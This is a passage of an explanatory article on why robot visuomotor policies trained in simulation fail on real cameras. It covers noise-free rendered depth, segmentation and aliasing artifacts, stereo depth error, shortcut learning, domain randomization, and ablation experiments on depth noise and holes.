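# Robot policies that depend on the artifacts of simulated cameras and depth sensors

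## What simulated cameras and depth sensors show that real ones do not

A visuomotor policy is a learned controller that turns images from a robot's cameras or depth sensors, often together with joint readings, into actions such as closing a gripper or placing a foot. Many visuomotor policies learn in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings move and renders the images its cameras would take. These rendered observations (the images, depth maps and label maps that the simulator passes to the policy) are cleaner and more regular than anything a physical sensor produces, and they sometimes contain information that no sensor could measure. A policy that depends on such features can do well in simulation but fail on a real robot.

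Engineers accept that risk because practice on real robots is slow, expensive and hard on the hardware. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out that a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, that nobody gets hurt when one falls over, and that it can repeat an experiment exactly. Controllers trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. Simulation also saves work in smaller projects. For *Manipulation as in Simulation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) steered a real arm by hand to record 50 demonstrations for each of two simple pick-and-place tasks, but had a simulator generate about 680 and 800 demonstrations for two longer tasks. They then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm with no further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

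Learning by trial and error directly from pixels takes a lot of computing, so many projects use teacher–student training. A teacher policy first learns with access to privileged state, meaning facts that the simulator stores but a real robot cannot sense directly, such as the exact pose of every object. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only sensor data, which during training consists of rendered images. Only the student is put on the robot. Because the teacher may act on facts that no image shows, the student has to reproduce those actions from whatever in the rendered images predicts them.

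Aljalbout and colleagues write s for the true state of the world and z for the observation that the policy receives. During training, z comes from a simulated sensor model, O_sim(z | s), and on the robot it comes from the real one, O_real(z | s). The perception gap is the divergence between these two distributions, averaged over the states that the real robot visits. It measures how much the observations differ but not how much this affects a given policy, which may ignore a large difference or fail because of a small one.

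### How a simulator makes an image

The renderer, the part of the simulator that produces images, starts from a complete description of the scene: the shape, position and material of every object, the lights and the camera. It can make a colour image by rasterization or ray tracing. Rasterization projects small surface patches onto the pixel grid, keeps the nearest patch at each pixel and colours it using a short lighting formula. Ray tracing follows light paths backwards from the camera, from surface to surface, towards the lights. *Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes ray tracing as typically slower but far more realistic where light reflects or bends, as it does on metal and glass.

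A simulator can render light realistically without modelling a real camera's flaws. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, many simulators built for speed assume an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare, colour fringing and the skew that appears when a sensor reads out its rows one after another. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, can model exposure, corner darkening and the sensor's response to brightness after rendering the image. Isaac Lab's *Camera* documentation page lists this step as off by default, and when a user turns it on, its settings stay fixed for the lifetime of the camera.

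A fast renderer may also sample the scene at only one point per pixel, whereas a physical pixel gathers light over its whole area. A rendered pixel that straddles an edge then takes the color of one side instead of a blend of both. This produces jagged outlines and, on fine patterns, stripes that do not exist in the scene. The effect, called aliasing, is worse in small images, which robot learning uses to save memory. The example camera in the Isaac Lab documentation produces images of 80 by 80 pixels, and with its lens settings each pixel covers a patch about 11 mm wide at a distance of 1 m. Without smoothing, the tine of a fork could vanish between sample points in one frame and reappear in the next.

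Producing a depth map takes almost no extra computation. To work out which surface is visible at a pixel, the renderer must already compute how far away each candidate is, so a clean depth map is a by-product, as Zhang and colleagues observe. In effect, the renderer sends one ray from the camera through each pixel and records exactly where it meets a surface. This gives ground-truth depth, taken directly from the simulator's geometry without a sensor model. Because no light has to return from the surface, a black cloth at the far end of a room gets a distance as exact as that of a white wall nearby.

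Even exact depth can follow either of two conventions, which are easy to confuse. In Isaac Lab, "depth" means distance measured along the camera's viewing axis, and the straight-line distance to the optical centre is a separate output. For a point 35 degrees off the axis, the two differ by 22%, so flat walls would appear curved to a policy that trained on one and received the other. Rendered depth also still differs from measured depth when the simulated camera copies a real product's optics. Stereolabs, which makes the ZED stereo cameras, supplies simulated models with the same lenses and lens spacing as the real ones, but its *Using the ZED in Isaac Lab* warns that the depth in this setup comes from the renderer, not from the company's stereo matching.

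A segmentation map labels each pixel with the object or class it belongs to. The renderer makes one by recording the identity of the surface each pixel shows. NVIDIA's *Outputs*, a reference page for its rendering software, describes the format as one integer per pixel, plus a table that translates integers into names such as "cup". Because the renderer doesn't have to recognise the cup from its appearance, the label is right even if the cup is in deep shadow or three pixels wide, and the label's border matches the cup's border as the renderer sampled it.

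### How a depth camera measures distance

A physical stereo camera has no geometry to read. It takes two pictures from points a few centimetres apart, looks for the same detail in both, and measures how far the detail has shifted sideways. That shift, in pixels, is the disparity d. With a focal length f in pixels and a distance B between the two lenses (the baseline), the depth z follows from similar triangles:

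z = fB/d

Near things shift a lot and far things shift little. The same relation fixes how errors behave. Differentiating it gives a change in z of fB/d² for each unit of change in d, and substituting d = fB/z turns this into the error formula, where σ_d is the typical error in disparity and σ_z the resulting error in depth:

σ_z ≈ z²σ_d/(fB)

For a camera with f = 640 pixels, B = 50 mm and σ_d = 0.1 pixel, fB is 32 pixel-metres. At 0.5 m, the disparity is 64 pixels and the depth error is 0.25 × 0.1/32 m, or about 0.8 mm. At 2 m, four times as far away, the disparity is 16 pixels and the error is 4 × 0.1/32 m, or 12.5 mm, which is sixteen times as large. A gripper can tolerate an error of 0.8 mm, but 12.5 mm is more than the thickness of a fork or a thin plate lying on a table.

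The value of 0.1 pixel is realistic. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues, 2017) reports a measured disparity error slightly below that for Intel's R200 camera, and its depth errors of 2.1 mm at 1 m and 8.0 mm at 2 m closely follow the square law. The camera is old, but the formula is still standard. Because error grows with distance, RealSense's current guide, *Tuning depth cameras for best performance*, recommends getting as close to the object as the minimum range allows. To compare camera models, RealSense measures the depth noise on a flat target and uses the formula to convert it into an error in pixels, which removes the effect of distance and baseline.

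Plain stereo works by matching visible detail, which a white wall lacks. Active stereo cameras therefore project a pattern of infrared dots onto the scene and match the dots. This works well on matt surfaces. However, the assumption that σ_d is constant is weaker for these cameras, because the projected light fades with distance and matching gets worse. Time-of-flight cameras calculate distance from the time emitted infrared light takes to return, so the stereo formula does not apply to them, but they have other sources of error.

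### What goes wrong in a real image

The most visible defect is the hole, a pixel at which the camera returns no distance. Zhang and colleagues find incomplete measurements on glass, because it lets the projected dots through, and on polished metal, because it reflects them in one direction. *Now You See That* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, adds holes in regions that only one of the two lenses can see, and simulates them by comparing left and right depth images. Dark or slanted surfaces also reduce the camera's range. According to a formula from Keselman and colleagues, the R200 can measure a white wall out to about 6 m but loses a dark, steeply tilted floor near the edge of its view at less than 2 m.

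The number of holes in a depth image depends partly on software settings. The R200 finds a best match for every pixel, then discards matches that fail any of several quality tests. Keselman and colleagues pointed the camera at a scene too close for it to measure, where every reading would be false. With the tests off, it returned values at 91.3% of pixels, and with the strictest preset at 0.5%. The strictest preset also reduced the camera's range on a white wall from 7.0 m to 4.2 m. Loosening the tests to reduce holes may therefore let through more wrong distances. The R200 writes a discarded pixel as zero, which a network trained only on images without holes treats as a surface touching the lens. Some systems add a validity mask, an extra image channel that marks which depth pixels hold a measurement.

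At the edges of objects, real sensors tend to report surfaces that do not exist. *Self Annotated 3D Geometric Learning for Smeared Points Removal* (Wang, 2024) traces many of these false points to pixels that receive two infrared reflections, one from the object and one from the background. The sensor then typically reports a distance somewhere between the two. Unlike ordinary noise, which scatters to both sides of the true distance, these errors lean one way and cluster where a robot would look for something to grasp. Microsoft's *Azure Kinect DK depth camera* describes the same mixing in a time-of-flight camera, and a related effect in the corners of rooms, where light bounces from one wall to the other. The camera's filters delete the ambiguous pixels, which may reappear when the camera moves. Stereo cameras blur edges because they match small blocks of pixels, and the R200 closes up any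 gap narrower than about 5 pixels, or 1% of the distance.

*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) sorts depth errors into range errors, boundary errors, pixels that carry the distance of the wrong surface, and invalid pixels, which it marks with a mask. Liu and colleagues divided them more coarsely into holes and wrong values, and trained networks to imitate both for particular cameras.

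Adding a little random noise at each pixel is a poor substitute for the whole scheme, because real errors do not look like that. Keselman and colleagues averaged over 1,000 frames of a static scene and still found bumps, because the same input produces the same matching mistakes every time. *StereoEngine* (2026) trained policies on simulated point clouds (sets of points in space computed from depth), with every point shifted at random by about 4 mm along each axis. The policies failed every real task in every trial, and other noise levels brought no meaningful improvement. The paper attributes the failures to missing regions, false edges and material-dependent dropouts, all absent from its noise. That explanation is a judgement from inspecting the data, though it agrees with what the camera makers describe.

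The robot itself also introduces defects into the images. *StairMaster* (2026), on a four-legged robot that climbs open stairs, models how vibration from each footstep disturbs the depth image. *HIGenNTO* (2026), on humanoids, lists the robot's body blocking part of the view and a camera mounted slightly crooked. Motion also blurs colour images, because the chip collects light for some milliseconds while the scene moves. But motion can help an active stereo camera, whose laser light leaves a grainy speckle that interferes with matching. When Keselman and colleagues spun the target slowly, the error fell by nearly 40%.

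A real camera adjusts its exposure as a robot turns from a dim corridor to a window, so the same mug changes brightness within a second. Its images also arrive late. Liu and colleagues measured about 0.15 s per frame for the network that cleaned up their depth images, and a hand moving at 0.3 m/s travels 4.5 cm in that time. A policy trained in a simulator that pairs each image with the current instant does not learn to compensate for this delay.

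### Five kinds of artifact

Some of the differences above only make real images worse, but others give a policy something to exploit. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score well in simulation by "abusing modeling inaccuracies". With images, a policy does this by learning a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right action in the training images but not in images from the real sensor. The table lists the five kinds of artifact that can provide such a cue.

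| Artifact | In the rendered observation | From the real sensor | A possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free depth | An exact distance at every pixel, with a clean step at every edge | Error that grows with distance, lasting bumps, holes, false points at edges | Locating a thin object by a depth step of a few millimetres |
| Perfect segmentation | The correct label at every pixel, with a border as sharp as the pixel grid | No labels; a recognition network has to estimate them from the image, with ragged borders and some missed objects | Steering towards a label that is never wrong |
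| Aliasing | Jagged edges and false patterns set by the sampling points | Light averaged over each pixel and softened by the lens | Reading distance or angle from the pattern of jagged steps |
| Texture or lighting regularities | A few materials and lamps, often with fixed exposure | Wear, dirt, clutter, daylight and changing exposure | Finding the target by one exact shade |
| Leaked state | A visible trace of privileged state | Nothing that corresponds to it | Following a marker that only the simulator draws |

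Leaked state can come from a default setting. NVIDIA's *Visualizing Semantic Data* notes that the standard colour output also captures the viewport's grid and any objects the user has selected, and that the user has to switch these off by hand. If a training script selected the target object, that object would be marked in every image. The grid would help in a less obvious way, because a policy could use its regular lines to measure distances along the floor.

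The kinds overlap. A segmentation map contains privileged state by its nature, but the two rows differ in intent. The engineer supplies the labels on purpose and expects a recognition network to replace them later, whereas nobody meant the policy to have the selection mark. The kinds also differ in how hard they are to fix. An engineer can switch off a grid in a moment, but needs a model of the glass, the projector and the matching software to reproduce a particular depth camera's errors on glass.

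Choosing a different kind of image exposes a policy to different artifacts. Many projects prefer depth to colour because, as Aljalbout and colleagues say, colour images are hard to render convincingly and depth has a smaller gap between simulation and reality. Using depth removes texture and most lighting from the policy's input, but leaves the policy exposed to everything in the first row.

### Three explanations of a failure on the real sensor

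A policy that works in simulation but fails on a robot may rely on some artifact of the simulation, but two other explanations are just as ordinary.

Artifact reliance means that a policy uses a cue that exists only in rendered observations. Suppose a robot that unloads a dishwasher has learned to find the rim of a mug by the perfectly sharp step in depth between the rim and the background. A real depth camera blurs that step. A different policy could still find the mug in the depth image by its overall shape, but this one has lost the only cue it used.

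When input is unfamiliar, the policy fails because real images differ from its training images, regardless of which cue it used. For example, a robot that picks up socks may recognise them by outline, which works as well in a real house as in a simulated one. If all its training rooms had white daylight, the colours under a yellow lamp in the evening are outside the range it was trained on, and the robot drives past the sock even though nothing it learned about socks was false.

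Missing information is a limit of the sensor. The sensor does not record what the task needs, so any policy using it alone would struggle. For example, when a robot with only a depth camera has to pick up a drinking glass, the camera returns the distance to the table behind the glass. Training on a million real images from the same camera would help only a little, perhaps by teaching the policy that a glass-shaped hole in the depth image sometimes indicates a glass.

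The three cases need different remedies. For the mug, an engineer can remove the clean step from the training images, which forces the policy to use another cue. The sock robot needs evening scenes in its training data. The glass requires a second sensor, which no improvement to the simulator can replace.

A low success rate on hardware does not distinguish among the three explanations, because all three predict it. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a policy on noise-free simulated depth to put a bowl into a microwave and close its door. It succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts in simulation and in 0 of 30 on a real arm with raw depth from a RealSense D435. The microwave's glass door shows up as a hole in the depth images, which suggests missing information. But the raw images also contained holes, which the policy had never seen in training, and lacked the clean edges that it may have learned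 to use.

The results for each stage narrow down the cause a little. The real robot never picked up the bowl, a step that comes before the door matters, so the glass alone cannot explain the zero successes. The other two explanations remain possible, and the camera may also have lost part of the bowl. When the team cleaned the depth images with a network that also uses the colour image, the policy succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts. But the cleaning fills holes, sharpens edges and brings the images closer to the training images all at once, so the recovery doesn't show what caused the failure.

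In hardware trials, a robot can also fail for reasons unrelated to its images. Friction, motor lag and the robot's control software all differ from their simulated versions, and NVIDIA's *What Is Sim-to-Real?* adds that small errors in perception can grow into large errors in action. A robot may drop a bowl several seconds after receiving the misleading image.

*Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) points out that experimenters cannot control noise and holes (missing values) independently on a physical camera. Switching cameras does not isolate either defect, because the project's wrist camera had about 15 times less depth noise than its room camera but about 8 times more holes. The researchers therefore returned to the simulator, where they could add noise and holes separately to the same error-free depth map.

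## Why training in simulation favours cues found only in rendered images

A policy can come to rely on rendering artifacts without any mistake in the training code. Take a student policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, that learns to copy a teacher's action a*(s) in each state s. Training changes θ to reduce this loss:

L_sim(θ) = average of ℓ(π_θ(z), a*(s)) over states s and images z drawn from O_sim(z | s)

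Here ℓ is a penalty that grows with the difference between the student's action and the teacher's. The engineer wants a low L_real(θ), the same average with images drawn from O_real, but the training formula does not include O_real. Suppose one set of weights finds a mug by its shape and another finds it by a bright outline that the simulator draws around it. If both reach the same L_sim, the loss does not favour the shape. If the outline gives a slightly lower loss, training moves the weights towards using it, even though the robot's real images will not contain it. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when all its images and rewards come from the simulator.

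Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, describe what a transferable policy should do instead. A policy π(a | z) and a sensor O(z | s) together produce an effective policy μ, which gives the action taken in each true state:

μ(a | s) = sum over z of π(a | z) O(z | s)

Aljalbout and colleagues argue that μ should adapt when the robot's dynamics change but stay the same when only the observation model changes. A policy that follows the outline has a different μ in simulation than on the robot. μ can stay the same even if the simulator doesn't copy the real camera. They therefore separate the perception gap from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality.

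*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) divides the observation gap into information that simulated observations contain but real ones lack, and differences in how the two represent the same scene, such as resolution or noise. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) uses the same division. The two parts roughly match missing information and unfamiliar input. Neither part covers artifact reliance because it is a property of a policy, and two policies trained with the same simulated camera can rely on its artifacts to different degrees.

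### Why an easy cue can beat a more reliable one

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, define a shortcut in causal terms. They divide an observation into a core feature u, which determines the right action, and a shortcut feature v, which merely accompanies it in the training data. When a robot picks up an object, u could be the object's shape and pose, and v a background texture that always appears with it. The ideal policy satisfies

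P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

Once a policy knows the features that determine the correct action, the other features of an image should make no difference to what it does. But if the two are statistically dependent in the training data, the policy can learn to rely on the irrelevant features instead. In recordings of real robots, this dependence usually comes from how people collected the data. In simulation, the renderer can create it, for example by computing an outline around the target from the target's position in every frame.

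Whether a network then uses v depends on how easy v is to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two features and amplified one to make it more available. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the amplified one, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was right less often. The researchers measured this bias against a statistically optimal classifier, so it shows that networks relied on the amplified feature more than its predictivity justified.

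In their theory, a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear building block, relies more on the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ is a number, not the effective policy, that measures how far the feature separates the two classes. μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network therefore relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24 times that of the other. The proof uses several approximations, so this threshold doesn't carry over to a robot's network, but it shows that the advantage in amplification need not be large.

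A network can favour a cue because it takes up more of the image. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, and found that it favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one better predicted the correct label. In simulation, a floor texture may likewise fill half of a robot's view, while the handle the robot has to grasp covers a few dozen pixels.

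A network can also fail to learn a more reliable cue because easier ones are present. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on strings of bits whose label depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd number of ones. This rule is harder to learn for longer strings. With 8,000 examples, both a plain multilayer network and a transformer (the architecture behind language models) learned a 16-bit rule when it was the only cue. Paren then added five easy features that were each right only 60% of the time. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to learn the always-correct rule once it reached 10 bits, or 14 bits when the easy features were only 2 bits long. The added features also lengthened the input, which may explain part of the difficulty. With unlimited fresh data, the multilayer network improved, but the transformer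 often did worse. Robot policies increasingly use transformers, but this difference may not carry over to them, because the experiments used bit strings and the two networks also differed in size and training settings.

A rendering artifact can be both reliable in simulation and easy to detect. If the simulator draws an outline around a target mug, for example, the outline always marks the correct object and is easier to detect than the mug's shape.

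### A distance estimate from two cues

Real cameras also measure depth, so depth does not divide neatly into u and v. The artifact is that rendered depth is exact and complete. On the robot, a policy should therefore rely on depth less than it does in simulation, but should not ignore it. A small calculation shows how training determines how much the policy relies on depth.

Suppose a gripper is 300 mm from a cup, and a policy estimates this distance from a depth reading and a colour cue, such as the cup's apparent size in the colour image. It gives depth a fixed weight w and colour the weight 1 − w. The colour estimate has a typical error of 20 mm, centred on zero and independent of the depth error. If D is the mean squared error of the depth reading, the mean squared error of the combined estimate is

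w²D + (1 − w)² × 400

which is smallest at w = 400/(400 + D). With exact depth, D = 0 and w = 1. With 3 mm of noise, D = 9 and w ≈ 0.98. If 16% of readings are holes that the camera records as zero and the rest are exact, D = 0.16 × 300² = 14,400 and w ≈ 0.03. The table gives the root-mean-square error for each weight, first under its training conditions and then when 16% of the depth readings are holes.

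| Depth readings in training | Best weight on depth | Error in training | Error with 16% holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 mm | 120 mm |
| 3 mm of noise | 0.98 | 3 mm | 117 mm |
| 16% holes, read as zero | 0.03 | 20 mm | 20 mm |

A policy using colour alone would be off by 20 mm, and the policy trained on exact depth would be off by six times as much. Adding 3 mm of noise to the depth during training hardly helps, because depth is still far more accurate than colour. This fits the real-world failure of the noise-trained *StereoEngine* policies, although the calculation cannot show that holes caused that failure.

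These round numbers are illustrative, and a network is not limited to one fixed weight. If it can recognise a zero as a hole, it can use depth for 84% of the readings and colour for the other 16%, which reduces the error to 8 mm. But it can learn to switch only if its training images contain holes. Without them, a validity mask has the same value at every pixel and colour adds nothing to exact depth, so learning to use either would not reduce the training error.

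The 120 mm error has two overlapping explanations. The policy relied on complete depth images, which only rendering produces, and the zeros that mark missing readings were unfamiliar input. If the robot had no colour camera, the loss of information would also contribute to the error, because nothing could replace the missing readings.

### How domain randomization works, and where it stops

Domain randomization varies textures, lights, cameras or noise at random during training, which breaks their correlation with the properties that determine the correct action. For example, if wooden, chequered and purple tables each appear equally often with every cup position, the table's appearance no longer helps to predict the action. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses this as a loss. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties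 x, such as an object's pose, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average loss over independent draws of x and e. If the correct label y does not depend on e, this pushes the network towards predictions that ignore e.

Researchers give two accounts of why varying the simulation during training helps on a real robot. Valassakis and colleagues describe the usual hypothesis that reality falls within the range of simulated worlds, so the policy only has to interpolate. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* that the variations need not look realistic, as long as they occur along dimensions that also vary in the real world. The second account fits cases where a policy relies on an irrelevant cue such as table texture. An engineer only has to make the texture unrelated to the action, so even unrealistic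 tables, such as purple ones, will work. The first fits cases where the policy fails on unfamiliar input, because the training images then need to cover conditions close to the real ones.

Randomization's main limit is that it removes only the cues somebody thought to vary. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential study, randomized the objects on a table, textures, lights, camera position and field of view, and image noise. It kept the table's height fixed on purpose, because height is hard to estimate from a single uncalibrated camera. A network trained this way can infer an object's position on the table from where it appears in the image, and would misjudge the position on a taller table. Similarly, if a simulator samples one point per pixel in every image, changing the textures does not remove the jagged edges this produces.

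Some cues can't be fully randomized because the task needs them. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) did not randomize the objects' textures and kept colour changes small enough to keep the objects distinguishable, because the robot had to tell them apart by colour. The policy could still have learned to depend on a particular rendered shade of red.

Randomizing one cue can increase reliance on another. In the two-cue example with 3 mm of depth noise, suppose random lighting raises the colour error from 20 to 60 mm. The best weight on depth then rises from 0.978 to 0.998. Varying the lighting to make the policy more robust would therefore leave it slightly more exposed to holes in the depth data. Experiments on depth and on appearance are needed to measure how large such effects are in trained policies.

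An engineer can also penalise dependence on v directly. Mozifian and colleagues found that adding an explicit penalty transferred better than randomization alone. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that training a policy's internal representation to suppress irrelevant visual factors reduced the performance lost when cameras, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise changed. Such penalties may make better use of the same variation, but they cannot reduce dependence on a property that is identical in every training image, because there are no differences to compare.

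### Diversity and fragmentation in the training data

More data doesn't necessarily weaken a shortcut. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. Each project's sub-dataset tends to have few scenes and viewpoints, and the sub-datasets hardly overlap, so the background can reveal which project an image came from and so the likely task. When the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

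To measure the problem, Xing and colleagues use mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. They divide it by the average entropy, or variety, of the two variables. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the result is

4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of viewpoint and task within both sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C = 0 and the score is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With eight equally likely viewpoints and eight tasks in each, C = 12 and the score falls to 0.25. However, the undivided mutual information is one bit in both cases. The viewpoint still reveals exactly which sub-dataset an image came from, and the score falls only because there is more variety to predict.

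Overlap between sub-datasets removes the link more directly, but it has to be balanced. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on the score that reaches zero when both sub-datasets contain all the same viewpoints and tasks. That bound fails if the viewpoints and tasks occur at different frequencies in the two sub-datasets. Suppose one sub-dataset uses the left camera in 90% of its recordings and, independently, a mug in 90%, while the other uses each in 10%. Every combination occurs in both, so the bound is zero, but in the pooled data the camera still predicts whether the object is a mug 82% of the time.

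A real-robot experiment in *CUPID* (2025) had this kind of partial imbalance. A robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in training, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which describes the same experiment, the policy succeeded in only 44% of trials against the white background linked to horizontal pulling. The failures often happened because the policy pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. After the researchers removed misleading demonstrations and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84% of trials.

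Xing and colleagues also tested their account on a real arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of one object from a left camera and 20 of another from a right camera. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials. When they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both cameras, success rose to 75%. The rates are uncertain because each condition had only ten trials, but the change is large. Variety alone could also lower success. In simulation, when they raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own, one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

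This analysis applies to simulated data when engineers build a separate scene for each task, with its own lamps, textures and camera. They can fix that more easily than a laboratory can, by sampling the scene and the task independently. The analysis applies much less to artifacts of the renderer itself. If every training image has exact depth, that exactness does not vary, so it shares no information with the task and the score is zero. Yet the two-cue policy depended on exact depth and was off by 120 mm. An outline computed from the target's position violates the assumption that relevant and irrelevant factors are independent within each sub-dataset. Adding more scenes with the same outline would not remove the shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that, for robot data in general, more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

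### Which cue a network actually uses

None of these results identifies the cue that a particular trained network uses. Xing and colleagues show that policies trained on large collections of data use shortcuts, but acknowledge that they do not pinpoint the correlations responsible. Predicting the cue would require knowing how available each one is, and researchers disagree on how to measure that. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a score based on the patterns that a network fits fastest, but someone has to name a candidate feature before calculating its score. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), how easily a network learns a cue depends on the network's architecture and training data as well as on the cue. Two policies with the same loss in simulation may therefore fail differently with the same real camera.

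*Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying identical commands on the robot and in the simulator to detect errors in the simulated dynamics. If the motions match, the images become a more likely cause of failure, but the test does not show whether the policy failed for lack of a clean edge, a texture or a depth value. To find out, an experimenter has to change one of these while keeping the scene and the policy the same, and see whether the actions change.

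## Experiments that degrade simulated depth one property at a time

In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed trained the same policy many times on the same simulated demonstrations, changing only how noisy the depth input was, how many holes it had, or how the validity mask marked them. The policy is an ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) model, which learns to imitate demonstrations and outputs its actions in batches. Each batch contained 16 small gripper movements, and the robot carried out 8 of them before the policy processed new images.

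### Fitting the noise and holes to a real camera

Rasool and colleagues began by measuring real cameras. They steered a Franka Panda arm by hand through 706 episodes of tasks such as stacking, pushing and opening drawers, with a RealSense D405 stereo camera on the wrist and a D435 on a fixed mount. To measure the wrist camera's noise, they fitted a plane to the depth readings from a patch of table 6 cm square and calculated how far the readings typically lay from that plane. At a distance of d centimetres, the fitted noise in millimetres is

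σ(d) = 0.35 × (d/20)^1.79

The exponent is close to 2, the value predicted by the stereo error formula. At the simulated wrist camera's typical viewing distance of 14.1 cm, the noise is 0.19 mm and the fitted hole rate is 16.4%. At the fixed camera's typical distance, they are 2.86 mm and 2.1%.

In the simulator, the researchers added random noise to each pixel independently. To make holes, they divided the 128 by 128 depth map into 256 square blocks and deleted each block with a probability equal to the hole rate. At the wrist camera's hole rate, about 42 blocks disappear from each frame, and the set changes from one frame to the next. The policy receives a deleted pixel as a zero in the depth map and a mark in the validity mask.

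A small network processes the depth and the mask, and its output is combined with the features from the colour image. The researchers tried three encoders for the colour image: ResNet-18, which started untrained; DINOv2, which was pretrained on ordinary images; and MoGe-2, a version of DINOv2 with further training on geometry. They tested all three on picking up a cube, and also tested ResNet-18 on stacking one cube on another. A motion planner supplied 150 demonstrations for picking and 1,000 for stacking.

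For each condition, the researchers trained eight policies from different random seeds and tested each on the same 200 episodes. Results vary by chance between training runs, so their significance tests treated the eight runs, rather than the 1,600 episodes, as independent samples.

### The effects of noise and holes

The table gives the success rate with colour alone, then the change in percentage points when the policy also received depth.

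| Depth input | Picking, ResNet-18 | Picking, DINOv2 | Picking, MoGe-2 | Stacking, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (colour only) | 47.9% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 43.9% |
| Exact depth | +8.2 | +8.6 | +8.8 | +17.1 |
| Measured noise, no holes | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 | +19.3 |
| 20 times the measured noise, no holes | +11.0 | +7.3 | +5.6 | not reported |
| Measured noise and holes | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +6.4 |

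Noise at the measured level did not detectably reduce performance. At 20 times that level, the wrist camera's depth was off by about 4.5 mm, and most of the gain remained. The gain stopped being statistically significant for every encoder only at 100 times the measured level, where errors were about 22 mm.

Holes at the camera's own rate removed nearly all of the gain in picking and most of it in stacking. Policies with holes scored 8.1 to 12.9 points lower than policies with the same noise and no holes. All four differences remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but their size is uncertain. For ResNet-18 on picking, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 19.8 points. Holes in the wrist camera alone did about as much damage as holes in both cameras, so the loss came from the wrist camera, which has the more precise measurements.

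Comparing policies that use depth with those that use colour alone is a less reliable way to measure what depth contributes, because adding depth also adds a network. To check this, Rasool and colleagues trained policies whose depth map held one fixed value everywhere. On stacking, this uninformative map raised success by 9.1 points, about half the gain from exact depth. On picking with ResNet-18, it lowered success by 7.1 points, which the researchers cannot explain. Comparing depth with and without holes avoids the problem, because both policies have the same network.

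Random noise may do so little harm because a network can average it away. If the errors at neighbouring pixels are independent, averaging over an 8 by 8 block reduces a 4.5 mm error to about 0.6 mm. Averaging removes less of the persistent bumps in real stereo depth, so the experiment shows only that these policies tolerate independent noise.

### Testing whether a policy uses its depth input

A policy can receive depth and ignore it, so the researchers changed the depth input of a trained policy and measured how far success fell. In the first test, blanking, they set all pixels to the camera's median distance in that frame and marked them valid, so the policy received a flat surface instead of a scene. In the second, they substituted a depth map from a random moment in another demonstration. This map looks normal but shows the wrong scene.

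| Drop in success, in points | Picking, ResNet-18 | Picking, DINOv2 | Picking, MoGe-2 | Stacking, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without holes, depth blanked | 40.4 | 34.9 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
| Trained without holes, depth from another scene | 8.1 | 29.8 | 33.2 | 14.5 |
| Trained with holes, depth blanked | 4.7 | 2.7 | 17.9 | 2.8 |
| Trained with holes, depth from another scene | 1.9 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

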